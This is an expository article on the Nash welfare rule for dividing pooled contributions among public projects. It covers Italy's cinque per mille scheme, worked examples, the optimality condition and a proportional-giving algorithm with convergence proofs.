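# The Nash welfare rule for funding public goods from individual contributions

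## Public projects, pooled money and the cost of giving separately

The Nash welfare rule divides a common pool of money among public projects when the contributors are the people who will enjoy those projects. Each person pays in a contribution and states how much they value each project. The rule raises each person's utility (a number for how well an outcome serves them) to the power of their contribution, multiplies the results together, and picks the division with the largest product. Many papers call it the Nash product rule. It belongs to social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. It suits groups such as the residents of an apartment block who share the cost of a courtyard garden, or donors whose favourite charities overlap.

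A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. When people pay for such goods voluntarily, they may give too little or give to the wrong projects.

### Too little money, or money badly divided

Suppose ten households share a street, and every euro spent on lighting is worth 40 cents to each of them. Each euro produces four euros of benefit, but the household that pays it gets only 40 cents back. A self-interested household therefore pays nothing and hopes its neighbours will pay, which economists call free-riding. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) traces the classic work on this problem from Paul Samuelson in 1954 to Bergstrom, Blume and Varian in 1986. The paper gives the main conclusion of that work as being that public goods get too little money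 when people decide separately how much to pay.

Even when people give generously, their separate donations can divide the money badly among projects, so that every donor would prefer another division of the same total. The Nash welfare rule mainly addresses this problem, while quadratic funding, which tops up donations with outside money, is chiefly a remedy for the shortage of donations. Brandl and colleagues set free-riding aside by choosing settings in which it is less of a concern. For instance, an employer who matches staff donations makes giving attractive, and a donor who has earmarked part of their income for charity has already decided how much to give.

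Dividing the money and raising enough of it are not entirely separate problems. People who expect a pool to spend their money on things they do not want will stop paying into it, so a bad way of dividing money can cause a shortage.

### Italy's cinque per mille

Italy's *cinque per mille* ("five per thousand") is a real scheme that comes close to this setting. Taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their personal income tax to a charity, a research institute, an amateur sports club or another eligible body by writing its tax code on their return and signing. This costs them nothing because the state gives up the money, which would otherwise stay in the general budget.

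The Italian online newspaper Il Post gives the latest figures in *A chi sono andati i soldi del 5 per mille* (2026). On the returns filed in 2025, 18,460,316 people signed, and their signatures will send more than €602 million to just under 96,000 bodies, the largest sum since the scheme began twenty years ago. The average is about €33 a signature, but people on high incomes direct far more than people on low ones because each signature directs a share of the signer's tax.

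Signing costs taxpayers nothing, but the bodies they choose may not receive all the money assigned to them. *A chi vanno i fondi del 5 per mille?* (Ferraro 2026), a note for an Italian observatory on public accounts, examines the previous round. About 35% of taxpayers signed, and because they earned more than average, they accounted for 55% of income tax revenue. Their signatures assigned €604 million, but the budget law capped the payout at €525 million, so the chosen bodies received €79 million less. The cap has since risen to €610 million. Il Post attributes most of the latest increase in the payout to the higher cap, and a smaller part to half a million additional signatures.

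Each taxpayer who signs can name only one body. In the latest round 15,744,457 people did so, while the other 2,715,859 signed without naming one. Ferraro explains that when a taxpayer picks only a field, such as health research, the state divides that money among the bodies in the field according to other taxpayers' choices. In the earlier round, the cancer research foundation AIRC received €50.3 million from signatures naming it and about €21 million more from this redistribution. More than half of all the money went to 100 bodies.

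Many Italians may simply put cancer research first, so this concentration does not prove waste. But the form does not let taxpayers record second choices. Someone who names a small local hospice might be nearly as happy to support a regional hospital, and so might thousands of others who each named a different small organisation. Brandl and colleagues argue that if taxpayers could list every organisation they approve of, the state could probably divide the money so that each of them saw more of it reach organisations on their own list. They offer this as a plausible guess and have no data on second choices, so the size of the loss is unknown. A very small model is enough to show how such a loss arises.

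### The model

There is a finite list of projects, each of which can receive any amount of money. In the most common model of participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, each project instead has a fixed cost and receives either all of it or nothing. Person $i$ has a budget $B_i$ and contributes an amount $C_i$, from zero to $B_i$, to the pool. A distribution $\delta$ divides the entire pool among the projects, giving $\delta(x)$ to project $x$. For example, $1.5a + 0.5b$ gives 1.5 units of money to project $a$ and 0.5 units to project $b$.

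Each person attaches a fixed value $u_i(x)$, zero or more, to every unit of money spent on project $x$. Their utility from a distribution is the sum over projects of money times value:

$$u_i(\delta) = \sum_x \delta(x)\, u_i(x)$$

This is linear utility. A project is acceptable to a person if they value it above zero. In the special case of approval preferences, called dichotomous in the papers, every value is 0 or 1, so a person's utility is the amount of money that reaches projects they approve of.

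In *Collective Choice from the Probability Simplex with Application to Donor Coordination*, Greger (2025) assumes that people care about how the money is distributed overall, not about whose donation paid for what. Donors therefore get no extra satisfaction from having funded a project themselves. Unlike a participatory budget, which comes from the city, the pool consists entirely of contributions from individuals who could have kept their money.

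A distribution is efficient (short for Pareto efficient) if no other distribution of the same pool is better for someone and worse for nobody. Brandl and colleagues apply this test only to contributors, so a change that hurts a non-contributor can still count as an improvement.

Linearity is the most questionable of these assumptions. It implies that the thousandth euro spent on a project is worth as much to a person as the first. It also implies that money on one project can always replace money on another at a fixed rate. For example, someone who values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 3 will accept one euro on $b$ in place of three on $a$, however little $a$ already has. Economists call goods that can replace one another in this way substitutes.

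In an example from Greger, four friends have €600 between them; two give €200 each and two give €100 each. All four approve of project $a$. The second and third friends also approve of $b$, and the fourth also approves of $c$. With linear utility, the only efficient choice is to put all €600 into $a$, because then each friend sees €600 go to something they approve of. An even three-way split would give the first friend only €200 and the others €400. Funding only $a$ is sensible if the projects are places where the friends might meet, since they get one well-funded place, but if the projects are charities, three of the four will probably object that a cause they care about has received nothing.

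For charities, Greger therefore prefers to treat the projects as complements, using Leontief utility, under which a person's satisfaction depends on whichever of their causes is worst funded relative to its importance to them. Greger also co-wrote *Funding Public Projects*, which presents charitable giving as a leading application of the linear model, so the two works differ on this point. The better choice of model must depend largely on the charities. Two foundations that finance the same kind of cancer research look like substitutes, but a hospice and a sea-rescue ship do not.

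### Two examples

Both examples have two people who contribute 1 each, so the pool is 2. The first, from Brandl and colleagues, has two projects:

| Two-project example | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Person 1 cares only about $a$. Person 2 gets something from $a$ but three times as much from $b$.

The compromise example has three. Brandl and colleagues give it in a general form, and Greger uses these numbers:

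| Compromise example | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Value of $x$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Here each person has a pet project that is worthless to the other, and both like $x$ fairly well.

### What people do when they give separately

Under independent giving there is no pool. Each person gives their own money directly to projects and takes everyone else's gifts as given. With linear utility, moving a euro to a project the giver values more raises the giver's utility by an amount that does not depend on what others give. So each person funds only their favourite project, or splits their money among favourites if several tie.

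The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing only their own action. Greger proves that a distribution is an equilibrium if and only if it can arise when everyone gives only to their favourites.

In the two-project example, person 1 funds $a$ and person 2 funds $b$, so the distribution is $a + b$, with utilities of 1 and 4. Let $t$ be the amount spent on $a$, which leaves $2 - t$ for $b$. Person 1's utility is $t$, and person 2's is $t + 3(2 - t) = 6 - 2t$. Raising $t$ helps person 1 and hurts person 2, and lowering it does the reverse, so independent giving is already efficient in this example.

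Every other distribution of the pool is also efficient, including the one that spends everything on $b$ and leaves person 1, who paid for half of it, with a utility of zero, so efficiency alone is a weak requirement. Any rule that picks a distribution other than $a + b$ here will therefore leave one of the two worse off than if they had both given separately.

The compromise example comes out differently. Person 1 funds $a$, person 2 funds $b$, and each ends up with 1.5. Had they both funded $x$, each would have had 2. The table gives the utilities of person 1 and person 2, in that order, for the four ways in which each can put their whole contribution on one acceptable project:

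| | Person 2 funds $b$ | Person 2 funds $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 funds $a$** | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 1 |
| **Person 1 funds $x$** | 1, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Whatever person 2 does, person 1 gets half a unit more from funding $a$ than from funding $x$. Likewise, person 2 gets half a unit more from funding $b$ than from funding $x$, whatever person 1 does. Brandl and colleagues point out that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each follow their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The waste does not depend on the exact amounts. Whenever $a$ and $b$ both have some money, moving one cent from each to $x$ makes both people better off, because each loses 1.5 cents' worth of utility and gains 2.

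In the general form of the example, a pet project is worth $1 + \varepsilon$ to its supporter, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Giving separately yields $1 + \varepsilon$ for each person and the compromise yields 2, so each person loses $1 - \varepsilon$ by giving separately. The loss is greatest when people only slightly prefer their own project to the compromise. It also grows with the size of the group. If ten people each had one unit to give, a pet project worth 1.5 to them alone, and access to a common project worth 1 to everyone, giving separately would leave each person with 1.5, while spending all ten units on the common project would give each person 10.

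In the compromise example, simply telling people about their shared interest would not help, because person 1 can know that person 2 likes $x$ and still do better by funding $a$. Greger notes that if people revise their gifts in response to one another, they switch immediately to their favourites, and then nobody has reason to change again. The two would need an arrangement that commits both contributions at once, such as a pool that pays out by a rule they accepted beforehand.

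With approval preferences the difficulty is milder. If every 1.5 in the example is changed to 1, $x$ becomes one of each person's favourites. It is then an equilibrium for both people to fund $x$, which gives each a utility of 2, but it is also an equilibrium for one to fund $a$ and the other $b$, which gives each a utility of 1. Neither person would gain by abandoning the compromise, so their only problem is finding it. A list of approved organisations on the Italian tax return would help them do that.

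### Two ideas named after Nash

Nash equilibrium and the product of utilities are both named after the mathematician John Nash, and Greger traces them to two separate papers from 1950. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome where separate decisions settle, and it need not be a good one. The product is a standard for choosing among outcomes. It comes from Nash's bargaining solution, which says that parties who can gain from an agreement should pick the one that maximizes the product of their gains. The Nash welfare rule uses the product with the contributions as weights.

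In the compromise example, the two ideas lead to different distributions. The equilibrium $a + b$ gives a product of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while spending everything on $x$ gives 2 × 2 = 4. But under Leontief utility, where projects are complements, Greger proves that there is only one equilibrium distribution, and that it is efficient and maximises the weighted product. Donors who keep adjusting their gifts in response to one another's would reach it without a pool, so the case for pooling in the compromise example depends on the assumption that projects are substitutes.

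## How the Nash welfare rule divides the pool

Write $|C|$ for the pool, the sum of all contributions. Among all the ways of dividing it, the Nash welfare rule picks the distribution $\delta$ that maximises

$$\prod_i u_i(\delta)^{C_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so the same distribution also maximises

$$F(\delta) = \sum_i C_i \log u_i(\delta)$$

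The sum of logarithms is easier to work with than the product and shows the trade-off more clearly. A 2% rise in a person's utility adds about 0.02 to its logarithm, so the effect of a gain or loss depends on its size relative to the utility that person already has. If two people contribute equally, raising one person's utility by 2% and lowering the other's by 1% increases the product, however large or small their utilities are.

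The product is zero if any contributor gets nothing from the distribution. If every contributor has at least one acceptable project, spreading the money over all the projects gives everyone something and makes the product positive. A distribution that leaves a contributor with nothing therefore never maximizes the product. Someone who contributes nothing has an exponent of zero, so their factor is always 1 (with the convention that $0^0 = 1$) and their values have no effect.

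### Why contributions are the exponents

Suppose person 1 contributes 9 and values only $a$, while person 2 contributes 1 and values only $b$. If $t$ goes to $a$, the product is proportional to $t^9(10 - t)$, which peaks at $t = 9$, so each project gets exactly what its supporter contributed. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) works through the general case, in which each person likes a single project that nobody else likes, and each project again receives its supporter's contribution.

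Without the exponents, the product is $t(10 - t)$, which peaks at $t = 5$. Person 1 then pays for four of the five units that go to $b$, a project worthless to them. Brandl and colleagues reject the unweighted rule because it ignores the sizes of the contributions, giving someone who pays in a few cents as much influence as the largest contributor.

Under the unweighted rule, a person could also gain by registering under false names. If person 2 registered as nine people with the same values, each contributing a ninth of a unit, the unweighted product would become $t(10 - t)^9$, and $b$ would receive 9 of the 10 units.

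Each person's contribution naturally enters as an exponent on their utility. Multiplying the utility by the contribution instead would multiply every distribution's product by the same constant, so it wouldn't change which distribution has the largest product.

Bargaining theorists derived the same form in a different way. Nash's original solution treats all parties alike. As *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) recounts, Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that if this symmetry requirement is dropped and Nash's others are kept, the solution still maximises a product of gains, but with each party's gain raised to its own positive exponent. Kalai's result does not determine the exponents. When people pool their own money, each person's contribution is an obvious choice for their exponent.

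### The condition for the best division

Calculus turns the maximisation into a condition that anyone can check by hand. Start from some distribution $\delta$ and add a tiny amount of money to project $x$. Person $i$'s utility rises by $u_i(x)$ per unit of money, so its logarithm rises by $u_i(x)/u_i(\delta)$ per unit. Weighting by contributions and adding up gives the rate at which $F$ rises, which can be called the project's score:

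$$s(x) = \sum_i C_i\, \frac{u_i(x)}{u_i(\delta)}$$

A project scores highly if large contributors value it, and even higher if they get little from the current distribution.

The pool is fixed, so extra money for one project has to come from another. Moving a little money from a funded project to one with a higher score raises $F$. At the best distribution, no such move is possible, so all funded projects have the same score, $\lambda$, and no unfunded project has a higher one.

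To find $\lambda$, multiply each project's score by the money it receives and add up over projects:

$$\sum_x \delta(x)\, s(x) = \sum_i C_i\, \frac{\sum_x \delta(x)\, u_i(x)}{u_i(\delta)} = \sum_i C_i = |C|$$

The middle step works because the sum in the numerator is just $u_i(\delta)$, which cancels. At the best distribution every funded project has score $\lambda$, so the left-hand side is also $\lambda |C|$, and $\lambda$ must be 1. The full condition is

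$$s(x) = 1 \text{ if } \delta(x) > 0, \qquad s(x) \le 1 \text{ if } \delta(x) = 0$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best attainable $F$ would rise if the pool grew and the exponents stayed the same. This gives a second way to see why it equals 1. If the pool grows by 1% and the extra money is spread in the existing proportions, everyone's utility rises by 1%, so $F$ rises by about 1% of $|C|$, which is the amount added.

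So far the argument proves that the best distribution meets the condition. Kroer and Peters also prove the converse, that any distribution meeting the condition is a best one, and there is a short way to see it. Suppose $\delta$ meets the condition and let $\delta'$ be any other distribution of the same pool. Then

$$\sum_i C_i\, \frac{u_i(\delta')}{u_i(\delta)} = \sum_x \delta'(x)\, s(x) \le |C|$$

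In words, the average ratio of people's utility under $\delta'$ to their utility under $\delta$, weighted by contribution, is at most 1. The logarithm of a positive number $r$ is at most $r - 1$, so $F$ is no higher at $\delta'$ than at $\delta$.

The inequality means that no other division of the pool gives people a percentage gain on average. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, call this property proportional fairness and trace it to Kelly's 1997 work on sharing network capacity. They confirm that when contributions are equal, the distributions that satisfy it are exactly those that maximise the product.

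### Where each person's money goes

A contributor may reasonably ask what their own money paid for. Brandl and colleagues call a distribution decomposable if it splits into personal parts, one for each contributor and equal in size to their contribution, with each part going only to projects acceptable to that person. The condition on scores supplies such a split. Let person $i$ pay project $x$ the amount

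$$\delta_i(x) = C_i\, \frac{\delta(x)\, u_i(x)}{u_i(\delta)}$$

The fraction is the share of person $i$'s utility that comes from project $x$. Someone who gets half of their utility from a project pays half of their contribution to it.

Three checks complete the proof. First, the shares of a person's utility add up to 1, so the person pays exactly $C_i$ in total. Second, a project they value at zero provides none of their utility, so they pay nothing towards it. Third, everyone's payments to project $x$ add up to $\delta(x)$ times its score, which equals $\delta(x)$ for a funded project because its score is 1, and for an unfunded project because $\delta(x)$ is zero.

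This matters most when nobody holds the pool, as when a service only recommends where each donor should send their money. Brandl and colleagues point out that donors are likely to ignore a recommendation to fund something they consider worthless. They add that the service only needs to announce the overall distribution, because each donor can work out their own payments from it without knowing anyone else's values or contributions. The same payments also provide a simple way to compute the distribution in repeated rounds, and economists can interpret them as purchases at personal prices.

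Decomposability depends on projects being able to absorb any amount of money. Kroer and Peters describe two people who contribute 0.5 each and each value a different project, where person 1's project can take at most 0.25. The product is largest when that project is full and the other receives the remaining 0.75, so half of person 1's contribution goes to a project they do not value. The full project has a score of 2, which cannot fall because the project cannot take more money. Charities that can use only a limited amount of money are common enough that the assumption of unlimited capacity is a serious restriction.

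### The two-project example

Person 1 values only $a$, while person 2 values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 3. If $t$ of the two units are spent on $a$ and the rest on $b$, person 1's utility is $t$ and person 2's is $6 - 2t$.

Suppose both projects receive money, so both scores equal 1. Only person 2 values $b$, so the score of $b$ is $3/u_2$. Setting this to 1 gives $u_2 = 3$. Since $u_2 = 6 - 2t$, $t = 1.5$. The score of $a$ is then $1/1.5 + 1/3 = 1$, as required. The distribution is $1.5a + 0.5b$, with utilities of 1.5 and 3.

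The table compares it with some other divisions:

| Money to $a$ | Money to $b$ | Utility of person 1 | Utility of person 2 | Product | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

The second row shows the division when the two people give separately. Moving one cent from $b$ to $a$ there raises person 1's utility by 1% and lowers person 2's by 0.5%, so the product goes up. In the third row, the same move would raise person 1's utility and lower person 2's by the same percentage, about 0.67%. In the last row, $a$ has a score of 1, but $b$ has no money and a score above 1, so the division fails the condition.

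All of person 1's utility comes from $a$, so person 1 pays 1 to $a$. Person 2 gets 1.5 utility from the money on $a$ and 1.5 from the money on $b$ (0.5 units at a value of 3), so person 2 pays 0.5 to each. The payments total 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

Person 2 has some reason to complain, because giving separately would have brought them a utility of 4 and the pool brings them 3. Their money still goes only to projects they value, but half of it goes to the one they value less. Efficiency and decomposability do not force this outcome, since $a + b$ has both properties too. The extra half unit for $a$ comes from maximising the product, which favours the person with less utility.

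The split depends on how strongly person 2 prefers $b$. If they value $b$ at $v > 2$ instead of 3, the same calculation gives $v/(v-1)$ for $a$. At $v = 11$, $a$ receives 1.1, which is close to an even split. At $v = 2$ or below, everything goes to $a$, even though person 2 may value $b$ up to twice as much as $a$.

### The compromise example

If both units go to the shared project $x$, each person has a utility of 2. The score of $x$ is then $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. Person 1's pet project $a$ has a score of $1.5/2 = 0.75$, and so does $b$. The condition holds, so the Nash welfare rule puts the whole pool into $x$, and each person pays 1 towards it.

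A pet project's score here is half its value to its supporter, so the compromise receives the whole pool as long as pet projects are worth less than 2. Giving separately stops being wasteful at the same value.

Neither person's money goes to their favourite project, and some donors might want a guarantee that theirs will. Brandl and colleagues use this example to prove that no efficient rule can guarantee this, because doing so would require the inefficient distribution $a + b$.

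Unequal contributions change the distribution. Let person 1 contribute 3 and person 2 contribute 1, so the pool is 4. If all of it went to $x$, both utilities would be 4 and the score of $a$ would be $3 \times 1.5/4 = 1.125$. This is above 1, so some money must go to $a$. Setting the score of $a$ to 1 gives $u_1 = 4.5$, which the distribution $a + 3x$ achieves. Person 2's utility is then 3, the score of $x$ is $3/4.5 + 1/3 = 1$, and the score of $b$ is 0.5. Person 1 pays 1 to $a$ and 2 to $x$, and person 2 pays 1 to $x$.

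The unweighted rule would put all four units into $x$ and give person 1 a utility of 4. Person 1 could get 4.5 by spending their three units on $a$ alone, so they would have good reason to leave the pool.

### Efficiency

No other distribution of the pool is better than the chosen one for some contributor and worse for none. Every utility at the chosen distribution is positive, so raising one factor without lowering any other would make the product larger, but the chosen distribution already has the largest product.

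### The scale of a person's values

If a person multiplies all of their values by 10, their utility from every distribution is 10 times as large, and every product grows by the same factor, $10^{C_i}$, so the ranking of distributions and the choice stay the same. Person 2 in the two-project example can report $(1, 3)$ or $(10, 30)$ and get the same result. People therefore do not have to agree on a common unit of benefit, and nobody gains influence by multiplying all of their values. Under a rule that maximised the sum of utilities, people would need a common unit and could gain influence by reporting larger numbers.

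Only the ratios between a person's values matter, so the choice of zero point affects the outcome. Suppose person 2 reports $(0, 2)$ instead of $(1, 3)$. Both values drop by 1, so person 2's utility falls by 2 for every distribution of the pool, and they rank the distributions as before. But the product is now $2t(2 - t)$, which peaks at $t = 1$, so $a$ gets 1 instead of 1.5. Zero has to mean that money spent on a project is worth nothing to the person, and someone who uses it to mean "my least favourite" will change the outcome. Greger similarly notes that the product depends on which numbers represent a person's preferences, even though rescaling them does not change the outcome.

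### One set of utilities, sometimes several distributions

Two distributions can tie for the largest product, but only if every contributor gets the same utility from both. Suppose instead that some contributor gets different utilities from two tied distributions. Utilities are linear, so at the distribution halfway between them, each person's utility is the average of their two utilities. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of the average of two different numbers is greater than the average of their logarithms. $F$ would then be higher at the halfway point than at either one, which contradicts the assumption that they were best.

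The distribution itself need not be unique. Brandl and colleagues give a case with four people who contribute 1 each and have approval preferences over four projects:

| | Approves of |
|---|---|
| Person 1 | $a$ and $c$ |
| Person 2 | $a$ and $d$ |
| Person 3 | $b$ and $c$ |
| Person 4 | $b$ and $d$ |

Every project has two supporters, so each unit of money adds 2 to the sum of utilities, and the sum is 8 however the pool of 4 is divided. Four numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the best distributions are those that give everyone 2. Both $2a + 2b$ and $2c + 2d$ do this, because each person approves of exactly one project in each pair. Any mixture of the two also does, such as one unit for each project. No two projects have the same supporters, so the tie is not caused by duplicate projects.

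The contributors are indifferent among these distributions, and Brandl and colleagues allow any way of breaking the tie. The choice would matter to the organisations running $a$ and $b$, which might receive the entire pool or none of it. A real scheme would need a published rule for ties, although Brandl and colleagues note that ties arise only for special combinations of values and contributions.

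### Splitting a contribution

If a person who contributes 5 registers as two people with the same values, contributing 2 and 3, their factor in the product becomes $u^2 \times u^3$, which equals the original $u^5$. The product is unchanged for every distribution, so the rule chooses the same distribution as before. This holds for any number of names, and also when people with identical values combine their contributions under one name. Under quadratic funding, however, dividing a donation among several names increases the subsidy.

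Kalai used this idea in bargaining theory to reduce any problem with unequal exponents to an ordinary Nash problem with more players. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) has a close parallel in its study of bargaining among players who are unsure of one another's type, meaning their aims and options. One weighting it considers uses each type's probability as that type's exponent, so the solution stays the same if one type splits into two identical types whose probabilities add up to the original probability.

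The Nash welfare rule weights people by their contributions, so someone who contributes €30 counts as much as thirty people who contribute €1 each. This is easy to defend when people contribute their own money. For a city budget, where residents have an equal claim on the money, Kroer and Peters's model allows equal weights instead.

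## Computing the distribution by repeated proportional giving

With two or three projects, the condition on scores is easy to solve by hand, but thousands of projects require a computer. $F$, the weighted sum of logarithms, is concave, meaning that between any two distributions it never falls below the straight line joining its values there. A search therefore can't end at a local maximum that is worse than the best distribution. Finding the best distribution is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve to any desired accuracy.

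Kroer and Peters tested a related program, which also allows limits on what a project can receive, on real participatory budgeting ballots. The slowest case, from Warsaw, had 14,897 voters and 134 projects and took 822 seconds to solve.

### Answers that are not fractions

Software can only approximate the distribution because the exact amounts may be irrational numbers, even when every value is 0 or 1. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four people who contribute 1 each. Person 1 approves of $a$ and $b$, person 2 of $a$ and $c$, person 3 of $b$ and $c$, and person 4 approves only of $c$.

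Projects $a$ and $b$ play the same role, so each receives the same amount $t$, which leaves $4 - 2t$ for $c$. The product of utilities is

$$2t\,(4 - t)^2\,(4 - 2t)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $2t^2 - 7t + 4 = 0$, so $t = (7 - \sqrt{17})/4$, or about 0.719. The other root is above 2, which would make the amount for $c$ negative. Project $c$ gets about 2.562.

Kroer and Peters note that the equivalent problem for private goods, where each unit benefits only its buyer, always has a solution in rational numbers. With public goods, a small change in the input can make the amounts irrational. In a six-person example from Greger, the rule divides a pool of 9 into 3 for one project and 6 for another. If one person approves of one more project, the amounts involve $\sqrt{22}$.

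Payments have to be rounded to the nearest cent anyway, so this does little harm in practice.

### The procedure

At the best distribution, each person pays for projects in proportion to the utility they get from them. Brandl and colleagues turn this into a procedure that can start before anyone knows the best distribution. Begin with some division of the pool. In each round, everyone looks at the current totals, works out what share of their utility comes from each project, and redivides their contribution in those shares. The new payments add up to the next distribution:

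$$\delta^{k+1}(x) = \sum_i C_i\, \frac{\delta^k(x)\, u_i(x)}{u_i(\delta^k)} = \delta^k(x)\, s^k(x)$$

Here $\delta^k$ is the distribution after $k$ rounds and $s^k(x)$ is the score of project $x$ at that distribution. Each round multiplies each project's funding by its score, so the funding grows if the score is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

In the two-project example, each project starts with one unit. Person 1 values only $a$ and gives it their whole unit in every round. Person 2 gets a utility of 1 from $a$ and 3 from $b$, so in the first round they give a quarter of their unit to $a$ and three quarters to $b$. The totals become 1.25 and 0.75. Person 2 now gets 1.25 from $a$ and 2.25 from $b$, so in the second round they give 1.25/3.5, or about 0.36, to $a$.

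| Round | Money to $a$ | Money to $b$ | Product of utilities | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 4.375 | 1.086 |
| 2 | 1.357 | 0.643 | 4.459 | 1.041 |
| 3 | 1.413 | 0.587 | 4.485 | 1.023 |
| 4 | 1.445 | 0.555 | 4.494 | 1.014 |
| 10 | 1.496 | 0.504 | 4.500 | 1.001 |
| Limit | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

After $k$ rounds, the distance from 1.5 is $1/(4 \times 1.5^k - 2)$, so each later round removes about a third of the remaining distance.

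The compromise example shows what happens to a project that should end up with nothing. The pool of 2 is initially split evenly among $a$, $b$ and $x$. The ratio of each pet project's money to the money on $x$ then falls by a quarter every round. After ten rounds, each pet project still has about 0.1 units, and each person's utility is 1.95 instead of 2. The amounts on $a$ and $b$ shrink towards zero but never reach it, so the distribution is never quite efficient, since moving a little from both to $x$ would still help both people. Decomposability, however, holds exactly from the first round, because nobody pays for a project they value at zero. Brandl and colleagues point out that this matters if a scheme stops after a limited number of rounds.

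Because people work out their own payments from the announced totals, no central body has to collect everyone's preferences. But people have to follow the agreed formula. If they each gave only to their favourites, the compromise example would return to $a + b$.

### Why the product rises every round

The proof, which Brandl and colleagues adapt from a 1984 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover, starts with what one round does to one person. Each project's money changes by a factor equal to its score. The person's utility therefore changes by an average of the scores, where each project's weight is its share of that person's utility:

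$$\frac{u_i(\delta^{k+1})}{u_i(\delta^k)} = \sum_x \frac{\delta^k(x)\, u_i(x)}{u_i(\delta^k)}\, s^k(x)$$

Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Apply it to the right-hand side, multiply by $C_i$ and add up over people. The weights on each project then add up to everyone's payments to it, which are $\delta^{k+1}(x)$. The result is

$$F(\delta^{k+1}) - F(\delta^k) \ge \sum_x \delta^{k+1}(x) \log \frac{\delta^{k+1}(x)}{\delta^k(x)}$$

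The right-hand side is the relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the old one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is positive whenever they differ, so $F$ rises in every round that moves any money. Since $F$ has a maximum, the gains must shrink towards zero, and so must the amounts moved.

### Why every project must start with some money

Even if the changes get smaller each round, the procedure may not be approaching the best distribution. In an example from Greger, two people contribute 1 each, and both value $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 1. The best distribution puts both units on $a$. But if both units start on $b$, each person gets all of their utility from $b$ and gives it their whole contribution again. The score of $a$ is 2, so this distribution fails the condition for the best one, but the procedure multiplies the amount on $a$ by its score, so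 that amount stays at zero.

A tiny initial amount on $a$ is enough to keep the process from getting stuck. If $a$ starts with 0.01 and $b$ with 1.99, the ratio of $a$'s money to $b$'s doubles every round, so $a$ has more than half of the pool after eight rounds.

The same reasoning completes the convergence proof. Suppose every project starts with some money and the procedure approaches a distribution where a project has no money but a score above 1. From some round on, that project's score would stay above 1, so its money would grow and could not approach zero. Brandl and colleagues conclude that $F$ always approaches its maximum, and that if only one distribution maximizes $F$, the procedure approaches that distribution.

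### Knowing when to stop

Cover also found a simple bound on the remaining error. By the identity behind proportional fairness, the average ratio of people's utility at any other distribution to their current utility, weighted by contribution, is at most the largest current score. Taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality again gives

$$F(\delta^*) - F(\delta^k) \le |C| \log \max_x s^k(x)$$

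where $\delta^*$ is a best distribution. (Brandl and colleagues state the bound for a pool of 1, so the factor $|C|$ does not appear.) In the two-project example, the largest score after three rounds is about 1.023. No distribution can therefore raise the geometric mean of the two utilities by more than 2.3%. The true room for improvement is smaller, about 0.2%, but the bound has the advantage that anyone can calculate it without knowing the best distribution.

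### The same problem in investment

Cover was studying investors who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If an investor keeps fixed fractions of their wealth in several assets, each period multiplies that wealth by a factor that depends on how the assets did. Over many periods these factors multiply together, so the best fractions maximise a product in which each possible market outcome is weighted by its probability. This rule is called the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. In the funding problem, projects correspond to assets, people to market outcomes, and contributions to probabilities.

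The two-project example corresponds to repeated bets on a fair coin. Money on $a$ is cash that keeps its value, and money on $b$ is a stake that is lost on heads and tripled on tails. Under the Kelly criterion, the investor stakes a quarter of their wealth each time, the same share of the pool that goes to $b$. Staking everything would maximise the expected payoff, but the investor would lose it all on the first heads. Maximising the sum of utilities in the public-goods version likewise puts everything on $b$ and leaves person 1 with nothing.

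Brandl and colleagues doubt that the investment literature offers a reason to adopt the rule, because the argument there for maximising the product depends on returns compounding over time, and a pool of contributions spent once does not compound. The mathematics still applies, and Kroer and Peters list further uses of the same optimisation problem in information theory, statistics and medical imaging.

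### How fast the procedure works

Greger's thesis left two questions open: how quickly the procedure converges, and whether it always settles on a single distribution when several are tied for best. Kroer and Peters answer the first. With $m$ projects and an even start, where each person divides their contribution equally among their acceptable projects, they prove that after $t$ rounds

$$F(\delta^*) - F(\delta^t) \le \frac{|C| \log m}{t}$$

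Renbo Zhao had independently proved the same rate in 2023. Kroer and Peters also explain why such a simple procedure works so well. They rewrite the problem in terms of each person's payment to each project, with a new objective that has the same best distributions. The procedure is mirror descent on this version of the problem. Mirror descent is a well-understood method related to gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the steepest direction. The form used here changes amounts by multiplying them, so they never become negative.

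There is also a direct way to see where the rate comes from. Let $D_k = \sum_x \delta^*(x) \log(\delta^*(x)/\delta^k(x))$ be the relative entropy of a best distribution with respect to the current one. One round reduces it by $\sum_x \delta^*(x) \log s^k(x)$. Applying Jensen's inequality to the people who pay for each project at $\delta^*$ shows that

$$D_k - D_{k+1} \ge F(\delta^*) - F(\delta^k)$$

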